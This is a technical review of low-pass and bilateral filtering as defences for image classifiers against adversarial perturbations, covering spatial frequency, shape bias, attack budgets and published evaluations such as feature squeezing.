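# Low-pass and bilateral filtering of input images as a defence for image classifiers

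## Background on spatial frequency, shape bias and adversarial attacks

An image classifier takes a picture, as a grid of numbers, and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks trained on labelled photographs. Someone who computes the right tiny change to a photograph can make such a network return a wrong label, even though a person would notice no difference. One proposed defence is to smooth every picture before it reaches the classifier. A low-pass filter, usually a Gaussian blur, keeps the coarse layout of a picture and weakens its fine detail. A bilateral filter averages only nearby pixels of similar value, so strong edges stay sharp. Smoothing is meant to remove the harmful change and make the classifier rely more on the coarse shape of objects, without much loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures.

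### What the frequencies of a photograph contain

Spatial frequency is how fast brightness varies across an image. In a 224-pixel-wide photograph of a tabby cat, stripes that repeat every 16 pixels have a frequency of 1/16 cycle per pixel, or 14 cycles per image. Hairs that alternate light and dark from one pixel to the next have a frequency of 1/2 cycle per pixel, or 112 cycles per image, which is the highest frequency the pixel grid can represent. A gradual fade from a bright side of the photograph to a dark side has a frequency of half a cycle per image.

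A Fourier transform splits the photograph into waves like these, each with its own frequency, direction and strength. Adding the waves together restores the photograph. The lowest frequencies alone give a soft cat-coloured blob on a rug, with the head and the curve of the back roughly in place. The highest frequencies alone give a flat grey field with whiskers, hairs and thin outlines. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) averaged the spectra of a standard set of photographs and found that natural images have most of their strength in the low frequencies.

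The claim in *Adversarial Attack across Datasets* (2021) that shape is low-frequency and texture high-frequency is only roughly right. The cat's stripes are a fairly coarse texture, while its outline, though part of its shape, is sharp and therefore a sum of waves at many frequencies, including high ones. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) lists edges as high-frequency content, along with texture and noise. A mild blur can therefore soften the outline of the cat's ear and leave the stripes in place.

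### Adversarial perturbations and how to score a defence

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a classifier err. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a cheap recipe for one. Training a network already involves the gradient of its loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. Normally the gradient tells the developer how to adjust the weights. An attacker computes it with respect to the pixels instead, and moves every pixel value by the same small amount in whichever direction makes the loss larger:

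η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here η is the perturbation, x the image, y its correct label, θ the weights and J the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on GoogLeNet with ε = 0.007, which matches the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the result, a panda that the network labels "gibbon".

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the success of such small changes mainly to their effects adding up across many inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. Suppose one unit of the network multiplies each number by a weight of size 0.01 and adds up the results. Changing every number by 0.007, in whichever direction increases the sum, shifts it by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. Random changes of the same size would typically shift it by only about 0.03, because they mostly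 cancel. Later attacks, such as projected gradient descent (PGD), take many small steps of this kind instead of one.

An attacker with no limits could replace the whole image, so every test needs a perturbation budget. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, count an altered image as an adversarial example if the classifier gets it wrong and its distance from the original is at most ε. The value of ε means little without a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change. Under the max norm (written ℓ∞), ε caps the change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value move up or down by up to eight of its 256 levels. Under the ℓ2 norm, ε caps the square root of the summed squared changes, so a few pixels may change a lot if the rest stay the same.

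Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. The two can differ greatly. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, tests them with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Its best-known ranking covers CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, at a max-norm budget of 8/255. In an April 2026 copy of that ranking, a network with ordinary training has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. The top entry has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy.

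That entry got its score through adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the network to label them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues used an early version to cut one network's error on adversarial images of handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Adversarial training remains the standard for judging filters that need little computation.

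### What the attacker knows

If f is the classifier and g is the filter, the defended system computes f(g(x)) for an input image x. An attacker unaware of the filter computes the perturbation against f alone, and it may no longer work once the defender filters the perturbed image. An attacker aware of the filter computes the perturbation against f(g(x)), and so searches directly for changes that still cause errors after filtering.

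Carlini and colleagues consider it a bare minimum for a defence to survive attackers who are unaware of it, and they argue that this doesn't show how it will do against attackers who have read about it. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which is to assume that the enemy knows the design and let security rest only on something small and replaceable, such as a key, which a fixed blur doesn't have.

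Attackers may also have partial access to a defence. *Keep It Real* (2025), on defences that compress images, distinguishes an attacker who does not know that the defence exists, one who can run it but cannot compute gradients through it, and one with complete access. The middle case matters because of gradient masking, where a defence hides the direction an attack needs without removing the weakness. Measured robustness goes up because the attack fails, but a better search method could still find the harmful perturbations. One network on the RobustBench leaderboard kept 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, but only 7.40% once evaluators added repeated runs of an attack that uses no gradients. Reported robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit, which a stronger attack may lower.

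### Damage without an attacker

Robustness also has a milder meaning, resistance to common corruptions. These are ordinary kinds of image damage, such as noise, blur, fog or compression, that nobody designed to mislead the classifier. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the usual test, ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories.

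Some corruptions are harder than others, so they divide by the errors of AlexNet, an older network. For each corruption type c:

CE(c) = (classifier's error rates on c, summed over five severities) ÷ (AlexNet's error rates on c, summed the same way)

The mean corruption error is the average over the 15 types, expressed as a percentage, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a widely used network, scores 76.7, so its errors are on average about three quarters of AlexNet's.

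This is an average over damage chosen without regard to the classifier, whereas adversarial robustness concerns the worst change within the budget. In the sum above, random noise moved the total by 0.03, while a deliberately chosen change of the same size moved it by 10.5. A classifier can therefore become much more robust to noise and still fail under attack.

### Shape, texture and the cue-conflict experiment

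The idea that relying on shape might make classifiers more robust owes much to *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). Geirhos and colleagues suspected that convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the dominant kind of image classifier, recognise a cat mostly by the texture of its fur. Many researchers had assumed that these networks combine edges into shapes such as ears, and those shapes into a cat.

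The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, but that might only show that networks handle unfamiliar kinds of picture badly. So the team made cue-conflict images, which look more natural and combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. They started from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as bear, bottle and clock, and from 48 texture images, three per category. The texture images for animals showed patches of skin or fur, while those for bottles showed many bottles together. The team used only images that all four of their test networks labelled correctly. They then used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the texture statistics of another, to make five images for each of the 256 pairings of shape and texture category, or 1,280 in total. The analysis leaves out the 80 images that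 pair a category with itself, because they contain no conflict.

Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions did not mention shape or texture. The networks classified the same images. When an answer matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, ResNet-50 22.1%, and the other three networks between 17.2% and 42.9%. For example, people classified a cat with elephant skin as a cat, while ResNet-50 rated Indian elephant as the most likely class. In a control experiment, people told to report the texture still showed a substantial preference for shape.

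The score that came out of this is shape bias. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, write it as

shape bias = nₛ ÷ (nₛ + nₜ)

where nₛ counts the answers that match the shape and nₜ those that match the texture. Say a classifier labels 1,200 cue-conflict images and gives the shape category 300 times, the texture category 500 times and something else 400 times. Its shape bias is 300 ÷ 800, or 37.5%. The 400 other answers drop out. What the score really captures is in dispute: *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) rejects the original conclusion, and *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) separates the cue that wins a conflict from the cues that ordinary recognition depends on.

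Some newer systems have narrowed the gap in shape bias between networks and people. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) still reports a shape bias of 20% to 40% for typical networks, against about 96% for adults. But *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports 52.9% to 73.8% for vision-language models when asked what an image shows.

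Geirhos and colleagues then tried to change the bias by repainting every ImageNet photograph once in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that local texture no longer indicated the category but the overall shape mostly survived. Training on these stylised images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The new network also performed better than the ordinary one on images with noise, low contrast and several other distortions that were absent from its training data, but it did worse on blurred images. The team guessed that paintings contain a lot of high-frequency detail and that the network had come to depend on sharp edges.

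The ImageNet-C results complicate the link between shape and robustness:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy on ImageNet | Mean corruption error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 76.13% | 76.7 |
| Stylised images only | 60.18% | 77.3 |
| Both together | 74.59% | 69.3 |
| Both, then ordinary images again | 76.72% | 73.8 |

Mixed training clearly helped, but the network trained only on stylised images, which had 81% shape bias, was slightly worse overall than the ordinary one. It did better on noise but much worse on zoom blur, brightness changes and compression. The improvement from mixed training may therefore come as much from the variety of the training set as from shape bias. None of these tests involved an adversarial attack, because the distortions were chosen without reference to the classifier.

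### The argument for filtering

The case for smoothing as a defence joins this work on shape to an older idea about where perturbations lie. It needs five claims:

- Adversarial perturbations lie mostly in high spatial frequencies.
- Filtering removes them.
- Training on filtered images makes a classifier use shape.
- Using shape makes a classifier robust.
- Clean accuracy survives the loss of detail.

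Each can fail alone.

*Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) argues that an attacker who must keep changes to an image small will avoid low frequencies. Its proof correctly shows that the total change to the pixels is at least as large as the change to the zero-frequency component, which is the sum of all pixel values. But the same bound holds for every other frequency, because each component is a sum of pixel values multiplied by factors of size one, so the bound gives an attacker no reason to prefer high frequencies.

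Measurements partly support the claim that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency. Yin and colleagues ran PGD against a network with ordinary training and found perturbations spread about evenly over the spectrum, which means they had far more high-frequency content than natural images have. Against an adversarially trained network, the perturbations shifted towards low frequencies. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, confined the attack to low frequencies and it still worked, even against strong defences, although people could see the change at their budget of 16/255. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) argues that the frequencies of adversarial perturbations depend on the dataset. It seems safest to treat high-frequency content as typical of common attacks on ordinary networks, but avoidable by an attacker.

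Even if the usual perturbation is high-frequency, a filter may weaken it without removing enough of it, and an attacker who knows about the filter can try other frequencies. When Yin and colleagues added single-frequency waves to images, the ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. They infer that an attacker who searches the low frequencies will easily find errors, so removing high-frequency content should not be expected to stop a worst-case attack.

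The claim that filtering makes a network rely on shape concerns what the network learns, and putting a filter in front of a trained network does not change its weights. Training on filtered images does change them, but colour and coarse texture also survive a blur, and the network may learn to rely on those instead. In the stylised-image experiment, the network with high shape bias was unusually bad at handling blur, which suggests that a network can use shape without relying on low frequencies.

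Shape bias also does not guarantee robustness to adversarial attacks. Many small pixel changes can add up to a large change in the output whether the network relies on texture, such as fur, or on outlines, and an attacker who has the gradient can target either. Relying on shape can also reduce clean accuracy, because some ImageNet categories, such as tabby and Siamese cats, have nearly the same outline. The network trained only on stylised images lost 16 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary photographs.

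The defence could also work for a reason unrelated to shape. If blurring removes the perturbation, robust accuracy will rise even if the classifier still relies on texture, such as a cat's fur. A rise in robust accuracy after filtering is therefore not evidence that the classifier relies more on shape, which has to be measured separately.

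## What low-pass and bilateral filters do to an image and to an attack

### Gaussian blur

A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, with weights that fall off with distance along a bell curve. If I_q is the value of the pixel at position q, the blurred value at position p is

GC[I]_p = Σ_q G_σ(‖p − q‖) · I_q, where G_σ(d) = exp(−d² ÷ 2σ²) ÷ (2πσ²)

The Gaussian filter's only setting is σ, the width of the bell curve in pixels. Paris, Kornprobst and colleagues (2008), in *Bilateral Filtering*, point out that the filter's weights do not depend on the image's content. Edges blur because a bright pixel affects a dark neighbour as strongly as another dark pixel at the same distance would.

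Because the same weights apply everywhere, the blur only changes the strength of each wave in the image. The share of a wave that survives depends on its frequency f, in cycles per pixel:

H(f) = exp(−2π²σ²f²)

A Gaussian filter's frequency response is the fraction of a wave's strength that the filter keeps at each frequency. With σ = 1, a wave that repeats every 20 pixels (f = 0.05) keeps about 0.95 of its strength. A wave that repeats every four pixels (f = 0.25) keeps 0.29, and one at the highest frequency the pixel grid can represent (f = 0.5) keeps 0.007. The tabby's stripes, at 1/16 cycle per pixel, keep 0.93, while hairs that alternate from one pixel to the next almost disappear. Halving the strength of the stripes requires σ = 3, which also blurs the outline of the ears over several pixels.

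The response falls gradually, reaching one half at about f = 0.19 ÷ σ. For σ = 1, that is 42 cycles per image in a photograph 224 pixels wide and 6 cycles per image in a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 picture. The same σ therefore removes much coarser parts of an object from a small picture, so blur settings don't transfer from one dataset to another.

Some defences instead remove all frequencies above a cutoff. In *Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations*, Shaham, Garritano and colleagues (2018) multiplied the Fourier transform of each colour channel by a disc of radius 65, which keeps only waves of up to 65 cycles per image. Their network, Inception-v3, takes images 299 pixels wide, so the cutoff is about 0.22 cycles per pixel.

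### The bilateral filter

Paris and colleagues trace the idea of smoothing without blurring edges to work by Aurich and Weule in 1995. Tomasi and Manduchi (1998), in *Bilateral Filtering for Gray and Color Images*, gave the method its current name. It adds a second weight to the average, which depends on how much two pixels differ in value:

BF[I]_p = (1 ÷ W_p) · Σ_q G_σs(‖p − q‖) · G_σr(|I_p − I_q|) · I_q

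W_p = Σ_q G_σs(‖p − q‖) · G_σr(|I_p − I_q|)

The spatial weight, with width σs in pixels, is larger for nearby pixels, and the range weight, with width σr in units of brightness, is larger for pixels of similar brightness. The filter multiplies the two, so a neighbour counts only if it is both near and similar in brightness. Dividing by W_p makes the weights add up to one.

A simple example is a single row of pixels with values between 0 and 1, where a dark area at 0.2 meets a bright area at 0.8. A ripple adds and subtracts 0.03 on alternate pixels, which is the highest frequency the row can hold. The ripple's size is close to the usual attack budget of 8/255, or 0.031. The filter's window is three pixels wide, with σs = 1 and σr = 0.1. The constants in front of the bell curves cancel in the division by W_p, so a neighbour's weight is exp(−1/2), or 0.61, times exp(−d² ÷ 0.02), where d is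 the difference between its value and the centre pixel's.

Inside the dark area neighbours differ by 0.06, which gives a range weight of 0.84 and a combined weight of 0.51. A pixel at 0.23 between two pixels at 0.17 becomes

(0.23 + 2 × 0.51 × 0.17) ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.51) = 0.200

The dark pixel at the edge, also 0.23, has a bright neighbour at 0.77. That neighbour's range weight is exp(−14.6), less than one in a million, so the bilateral filter averages the pixel almost entirely with its dark neighbour and outputs 0.21. A Gaussian blur with the same window weights the three pixels 0.274, 0.452 and 0.274 whatever their values, and raises the same pixel to 0.36.

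| | Dark, third from edge | Dark, second | Dark, at edge | Bright, at edge | Bright, second | Bright, third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.197 | 0.203 | 0.362 | 0.638 | 0.797 | 0.803 |
| Bilateral filter | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.210 | 0.790 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

Both filters nearly cancel the ripple, but the blur shrinks the jump at the edge from 0.54 to 0.28, while the bilateral filter leaves it at 0.58, close to its value of 0.6 before the ripple.

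Paris and colleagues note that raising the spatial width σs does not blur an edge as long as the range width σr is smaller than the jump in brightness across it. Raising σr flattens the range weight and gradually turns the filter into an ordinary Gaussian blur. A wider filter usually smooths more, but Tomasi and Manduchi found an exception. With σr = 100 on a scale of about 250 grey levels, raising σs from 3 to 10 pixels brought fine detail back in a hazy, low-contrast form. When the window is this wide, the spatial weight has little effect and the filter mostly remaps grey levels.

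The right filter settings for a defence depend on the attack. *Unifying Bilateral Filtering and Adversarial Training for Robust Neural Networks* (Ratzlaff and Li, 2018) used windows of 3 to 5 pixels against attacks that take many small steps, because these attacks leave very faint perturbations. Against one-step attacks, which change every pixel by the same amount, it widened the window to 7 pixels and raised σs from 0.5 to 3.

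Filtering the red, green and blue channels separately smooths each by a different amount near an edge, which produces false colours. Tomasi and Manduchi show an example in which a pink-purple band appears between a red jacket and a blue sky. They avoid this by measuring the difference between two pixels across all three channels at once, preferably in a colour space that matches human judgements of similarity.

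### Low frequencies, edges and shape

What a bilateral filter does to a wave depends on the wave's amplitude and on the surrounding pixels, so the filter has no frequency response and is not a low-pass filter. In the example above, it shrank a ripple of ±0.03 to about ±0.0002. If the ripple were ±0.15 at the same frequency, neighbouring pixels in the dark area would differ by 0.3, the range weight would drop to 0.011, and 97% of the ripple would survive. A Gaussian blur would weaken both ripples by the same factor.

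The high frequencies that survive bilateral filtering are mostly those that make up strong edges. Paris and colleagues therefore note that the filter's output is not band-limited, meaning that there is no upper limit on the frequencies it can contain. In Tomasi and Manduchi's test picture of a kitten, the whiskers stay crisp even though they are much thinner than the filter's window, because the filter averages whisker pixels only with other whisker pixels. A Gaussian blur of similar width would wipe them out.

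Running the bilateral filter repeatedly takes the picture even further from a low-pass version. The result approaches flat patches of colour with hard borders, like a cartoon. Paris and colleagues also describe a "staircase effect", in which the filter sharpens some edges and turns smooth shading into steps. These new steps add high frequencies to the picture.

"Low-frequency" and "shape" therefore do not always refer to the same content. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, chose the bilateral filter partly because it preserves shapes, and they describe Gaussian blur as losing shape information along with fine texture. Both filters keep the rough arrangement of large parts, so they differ on shape only if the word means a crisp outline, which the bilateral filter keeps and Gaussian blur damages.

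Neither filter separates outlines from textures. A mild blur leaves a tabby's stripes in place. The bilateral filter smooths low-contrast detail and keeps high-contrast detail, so it removes faint fur but keeps a zebra's stripes, and it may erase the outline of a grey cat on a grey rug. A network that does well on bilaterally filtered images may be relying on sharp outlines, which are high-frequency content, so the result is not evidence that the network uses low frequencies.

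### What an attacker who knows the filter faces

*Guessing Smart* (2018) reports that most attacks of the time produced high-frequency perturbations, and that most of the winning defences in a 2017 competition relied on denoising, median filters or random transforms, all of which weaken such perturbations. This made filters look promising, but an attacker who knows about the filter can adapt. For a linear filter such as Gaussian blur, the attacker can work out how in a few lines of algebra.

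Write the filter as a matrix K, so that the network receives Kx instead of x. If the attacker adds a perturbation δ, the network receives

K(x + δ) = Kx + Kδ

so the perturbation passes through the filter as if the image were not there. Let L(u) be the network's loss when its input is u. By the chain rule, the gradient that the attacker needs is

∇ₓ L(Kx) = Kᵀ · ∇L(Kx)

where ∇L(Kx) is the network's own gradient at the filtered image. A Gaussian blur is symmetric, so Kᵀ equals K away from the borders of the image, and the attacker's gradient is simply the network's gradient after blurring. Nothing hides it. The filter multiplies each frequency of the gradient by H(f), and a standard attack that follows this gradient will drift towards the low frequencies without anyone telling it to.

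To deliver a wave of a given strength to the network, the attacker has to enlarge it by 1 ÷ H(f) beforehand. For σ = 1:

| Frequency (cycles per pixel) | Share that passes the blur | Enlargement needed | What remains of a wave of strength 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.05 times | 7.6/255 |
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 3.4 times | 2.3/255 |
| 0.5 | 0.007 | 139 times | 0.06/255 |

The filter removes almost all of an 8/255 perturbation that varies from pixel to pixel, but only 5% of one made of waves 20 pixels long. An attacker can therefore get a perturbation through the filter by using low frequencies, though whether it fools the network depends on how sensitive the network is at those frequencies. In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) found that adversarial perturbations are abundant at low frequencies, and Sharma and colleagues got similar attacks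 past strong defences.

The blur still makes an attack somewhat harder. Suppose the network's gradient is equally strong at every frequency, like random noise. To a first approximation, an attack with an ℓ2 budget can raise the loss by at most the budget times the length of the gradient. A blur with σ = 1 cuts that length to 1 ÷ (2√π), or about 28%, of its original value, so the attacker needs roughly 3.5 times the budget for the same effect. The ratio is about the same under the max norm, if the gradient really looks like noise. This gain may be too small to be useful. The panda that GoogLeNet mislabelled had pixel changes of 0.007, and 3.5 times that is about 0.025, which is still within the usual budget of 0.031.

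Shaham and colleagues worked out a more general version. They describe the image as a sum of basis patterns, which may be waves but can also be wavelets or principal components, and let D contain only the patterns that the defence keeps. Their "filtered gradient attack" replaces the network's gradient with

D · Dᵀ · ∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)

which deletes every part of the gradient that the defence would have deleted anyway. A low-frequency attack is the special case in which D holds the slow waves. With their disc of radius 65, about 15% of the waves remain. This sounds restrictive, but on a colour image 299 pixels wide it leaves some 40,000 numbers for the attacker to choose freely, and the filter weakens none of them. Small changes add up across so many numbers, as in the earlier example with 150,528.

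The way an attack is computed can still waste part of its budget. Shaham and colleagues filter the gradient and then take the sign of each entry, so every pixel moves by the full ε. This turns a smooth wave into blocks with hard borders, which the defence then softens. They also tried backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), a method for attacking filters whose gradient is hard to compute. BPDA runs the image through the filter but computes the gradient as if the filter had returned the image unchanged. Against a blur, this works worse than using the exact gradient, because much of the budget goes to high-frequency changes that the blur removes before they reach the network. A poor score for BPDA against a blur is therefore weak evidence that the blur works.

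For nonlinear filters, Stalder and colleagues use the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each output pixel changes when each input pixel changes slightly. If a is a small perturbation that would fool the network, the attacker must add J⁻¹a to the image before filtering, where J is the filter's Jacobian at that image. The attack has to grow by a factor between 1 ÷ λmax and 1 ÷ λmin, where λmax and λmin are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of J. For a Gaussian blur, these eigenvalues are the values of H(f), which gives the table above.

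Stalder and colleagues build a geometric theory of filters and noise on this step. They assume an ideal filter that leaves clean images unchanged and weakens every deviation from them, so every attack would have to be larger to succeed. They acknowledge that all real filters alter clean images, but Gaussian and bilateral filters also fail to weaken some deviations. Tomasi and Manduchi show that adding a constant to the whole image adds the same constant to the output of a bilateral filter. A uniform change in brightness therefore passes at full strength, and λmax is 1.

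The bilateral filter can also leave a perturbation with a sharp border intact. If an attacker raises every dark pixel in the earlier row, without the ripple, by 0.03, the dark pixels still resemble each other and differ from the bright ones, so the filter returns the dark area at 0.23 right up to the edge. The perturbation's hard border gives it plenty of high-frequency content, but it passes intact because that border coincides with an edge of the picture. A Gaussian blur with a three-pixel window would reduce the perturbation to 0.022 at the edge. Ratzlaff and Li justify bilateral filtering by arguing that natural images are mostly smooth between edges and adversarial perturbations are not. This describes attacks computed without the filter, but an attacker who knows about it can look for perturbations that are also smooth between edges.

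### Filtering at inference, in training, or in both

A developer can put the filter in three places, and robustness then means something different in each.

Filtering only at inference requires no retraining, so it can be used with any existing network, but a network that learned from sharp images then receives smoothed ones. Shaham and colleagues applied their filters this way to 1,000 photographs. Low-pass filtering reduced Inception-v3's accuracy on the unaltered photographs from 95.6% to 85.5%, and that of the related Inception-v4 from 96.7% to 89%. They had chosen the filter strength that worked best against attackers unaware of the filter, so a weaker blur would presumably have reduced accuracy less. The filtered system may also give more shape answers on cue-conflict images simply because the blur weakens the competing texture, even though what the network has learned is unchanged.

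If images are filtered only during training, the network learns from smoothed images but classifies sharp ones, so an attacker's perturbation reaches it at full strength at every frequency. Any robustness has to come from the weights, and there is reason to doubt that it will. When gradient descent trains a linear classifier, each update adds a multiple of a training image to the weights. If the training images contain no high frequencies, neither do the updates, and the weights keep whatever random response to high frequencies they started with. (Weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights, would reduce this response.) The same is roughly true of the first layer of a deep network. The network has learned nothing useful from fine detail but may still react to it, and an attacker can exploit that reaction.

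For studying shape bias, though, filtering only the training images is the cleanest design. Both networks are tested on the same images, so any difference in shape bias must come from training. The experiment with stylised images was designed the same way.

Filtering during both training and inference lets the network adapt to the kind of image it will receive, so clean accuracy should fall less. Ratzlaff and Li made the bilateral filter the first layer of a network they call BFNet, and its settings can be trained along with the weights. In their ImageNet tests they kept weights from ordinary training, so they filtered only at inference, but on smaller images they trained the network and filter together. The filter's strength can differ between the two stages. Stalder and colleagues ran 10 passes of the bilateral filter during training and 50 at inference in several experiments, and 20 and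 100 with their largest network.

However, training may undo the filter. At f = 0.25, a Gaussian blur reduces a wave to 0.29 of its strength, and a first layer that multiplies this wave by 3.4 restores it. If fine detail helps to classify the training images, training will favour weights that do this. If the first layer undid the whole blur, the system would compute the same function as an unfiltered network and be just as easy to attack. But the first layer would have to multiply the fastest waves by 139, which a network is unlikely to learn, and it can't restore waves that a filter has deleted completely.

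cleverhans' *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022) works through a similar effect for random transformations. Its toy classifier looks only at the sign of a number, and the defence adds a random shift first. Training on shifted numbers leads the classifier to correct for the average shift, which gives back some of the robustness that the shift had provided. A majority vote over many random shifts gives back the rest. A fixed blur has no randomness to average out, but the first half of the argument carries over: the better a network learns to ignore the filter, the less the filter protects it.

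Running time is rarely an obstacle to bilateral filtering, because faster methods exist than the direct one. A direct implementation compares every pixel with every other, so its running time grows with the square of the number of pixels. Comparing only pixels within 2σs of each other reduces this to the number of pixels times σs², which is still slow for wide filters. Paris and colleagues report that the direct method takes several minutes on a one-megapixel image. They recommend the bilateral grid, which treats brightness as a third dimension alongside the image's two, applies a Gaussian blur in that space at low resolution, and reads the result back. It took about a second for several megapixels, and a few milliseconds on 2008 graphics hardware. Ratzlaff and Li used a related method, the permutohedral lattice. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of pixels, and an attacker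 or a training program can compute gradients through it.

With small windows, even the direct method takes little computation. Stalder and colleagues used one pass with a window of 5 by 5 pixels and nine with a window of 3 by 3. On a CIFAR-10 image, these ten passes take about 3.6 million arithmetic operations, about 0.2% of the 1.69 billion needed for the smallest of their adversarially trained networks.

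## Tests against attackers who ignore the filter

The simplest way to test a filter is to compute adversarial perturbations against the classifier without the filter, then filter the perturbed images and count how many the classifier labels correctly again. The same adversarial images can be used to test any number of filters. Most of the early evidence for smoothing came from tests like this.

Scores from different studies are hard to compare because the studies divide by different totals. Suppose a classifier labels 700 of 1,000 photographs correctly, an attack reduces that to 20, and a blur raises it to 500. Robust accuracy is 50% if the study counts all 1,000 photographs, but 71% if it counts only the 700 that were labelled correctly before the attack.

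A good score on these tests means that the perturbations found by a standard attack are fragile. The attack stops once it finds one of the many perturbations that fool the classifier, and the filter only has to disrupt that one. The tests don't include a search for others that would still fool the classifier after filtering.

Some real attackers do work without knowing the defence, though. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) computed one fixed noise pattern against a single pathology model, a network that analyses microscope images of tissue. The same pattern lowered the accuracy of six other models whose weights they had not used. It had less effect on images of smooth muscle, which they attribute to the pattern being high-frequency noise and the muscle having an even, low-frequency texture.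 A blur should weaken a pattern like this, at least while attackers don't know about the blur.

### Smoothing images for a trained classifier

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) ran the broadest of the early tests in *Feature Squeezing*. Squeezing means simplifying an image so that many slightly different versions become the same. Their squeezers included a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value in a small window around it, and non-local means, which averages small patches that look alike, even if they are some distance apart. Like the bilateral filter, both smooth faint variation and mostly keep edges.

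They retrained nothing. For each dataset they took 100 images that the network labelled correctly and attacked them with up to seven methods, some of them aimed at two different wrong labels. Their ImageNet classifier was MobileNet, a small network designed for phones. Some of its results were:

| Attack on MobileNet | No filter | Median, 2×2 window | Median, 3×3 window | Non-local means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
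| FGSM (one step) | 1% | 22% | 33% | 10% |
| BIM (many small steps) | 0% | 28% | 41% | 25% |
| DeepFool (smallest ℓ2 change) | 11% | 72% | 66% | 57% |
| Carlini–Wagner, small ℓ2 change | 10% | 81% | 77% | 87% |
| Carlini–Wagner, few pixels changed | 0% | 85% | 81% | 43% |
| Average over all nine attacks | 2.8% | 68.1% | 67.2% | 57.1% |
| No attack | 69.7% | 65.4% | 62.1% | 65.4% |

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a one-step attack from Goodfellow and colleagues. The two Carlini–Wagner rows are for attacks whose target is the next label in the list.

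The last row, for clean images, includes photographs that MobileNet gets wrong without any attack, so the 2×2 median filter appears more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. If the attacked images also included those photographs, the 68.1% would become a robust accuracy of about 47%. On CIFAR-10, the same filter raised average accuracy on attacked images from 2.3% to 77.3% and lowered clean accuracy from 94.8% to 89.3%.

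The filters worked better against DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attacks than against FGSM. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner search for the smallest change that gets a wrong label, so their images end up only slightly past the point where the label flips, and slight smoothing restores the correct label for many of them. FGSM changes every pixel by the full budget. Its perturbations on ImageNet had an average ℓ2 size of 3.0, against 0.67 for the Carlini–Wagner attack in the fourth row, and most of them still fooled the classifier after every filter. Xu and colleagues also suspect that perturbation size explains the difference. They used small budgets, about 2/255 per pixel for FGSM on ImageNet and about 1/255 for BIM, so the filters would presumably have done even worse against the usual 8/255.

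Median filtering works better than non-local means against attacks that change only a few pixels but change them a lot. A median filter discards an isolated extreme value, while non-local means leaves much of it in place because few patches resemble the one around it. A bilateral filter should have the same problem as non-local means. When it filters a lone bright pixel in a dark area, it gives the neighbouring pixels a range weight close to zero, so the bright pixel comes out almost unchanged.

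Xu and colleagues used squeezers to detect attacks and did not recommend any squeezer as a defence on its own, since an attacker could exploit it. Their detector classifies an image before and after squeezing, adds up the differences between the two lists of class probabilities, and rejects the image if the total is above a threshold. With three squeezers, it caught 85.9% of successful attacks on ImageNet, but only 43% of those made with FGSM, and raised false alarms on 8.3% of clean images.

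They also tried an attack, designed by other researchers, that took the detector into account. It beat their detector on 68% of images of handwritten digits when it could change pixels without limit. When they clipped the finished perturbations to 30% of the brightness range, success fell to 1%. But a real attacker would search within the limit from the start, so the 1% is probably far too low. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that stronger settings of existing attacks get past the detector with little visible distortion.

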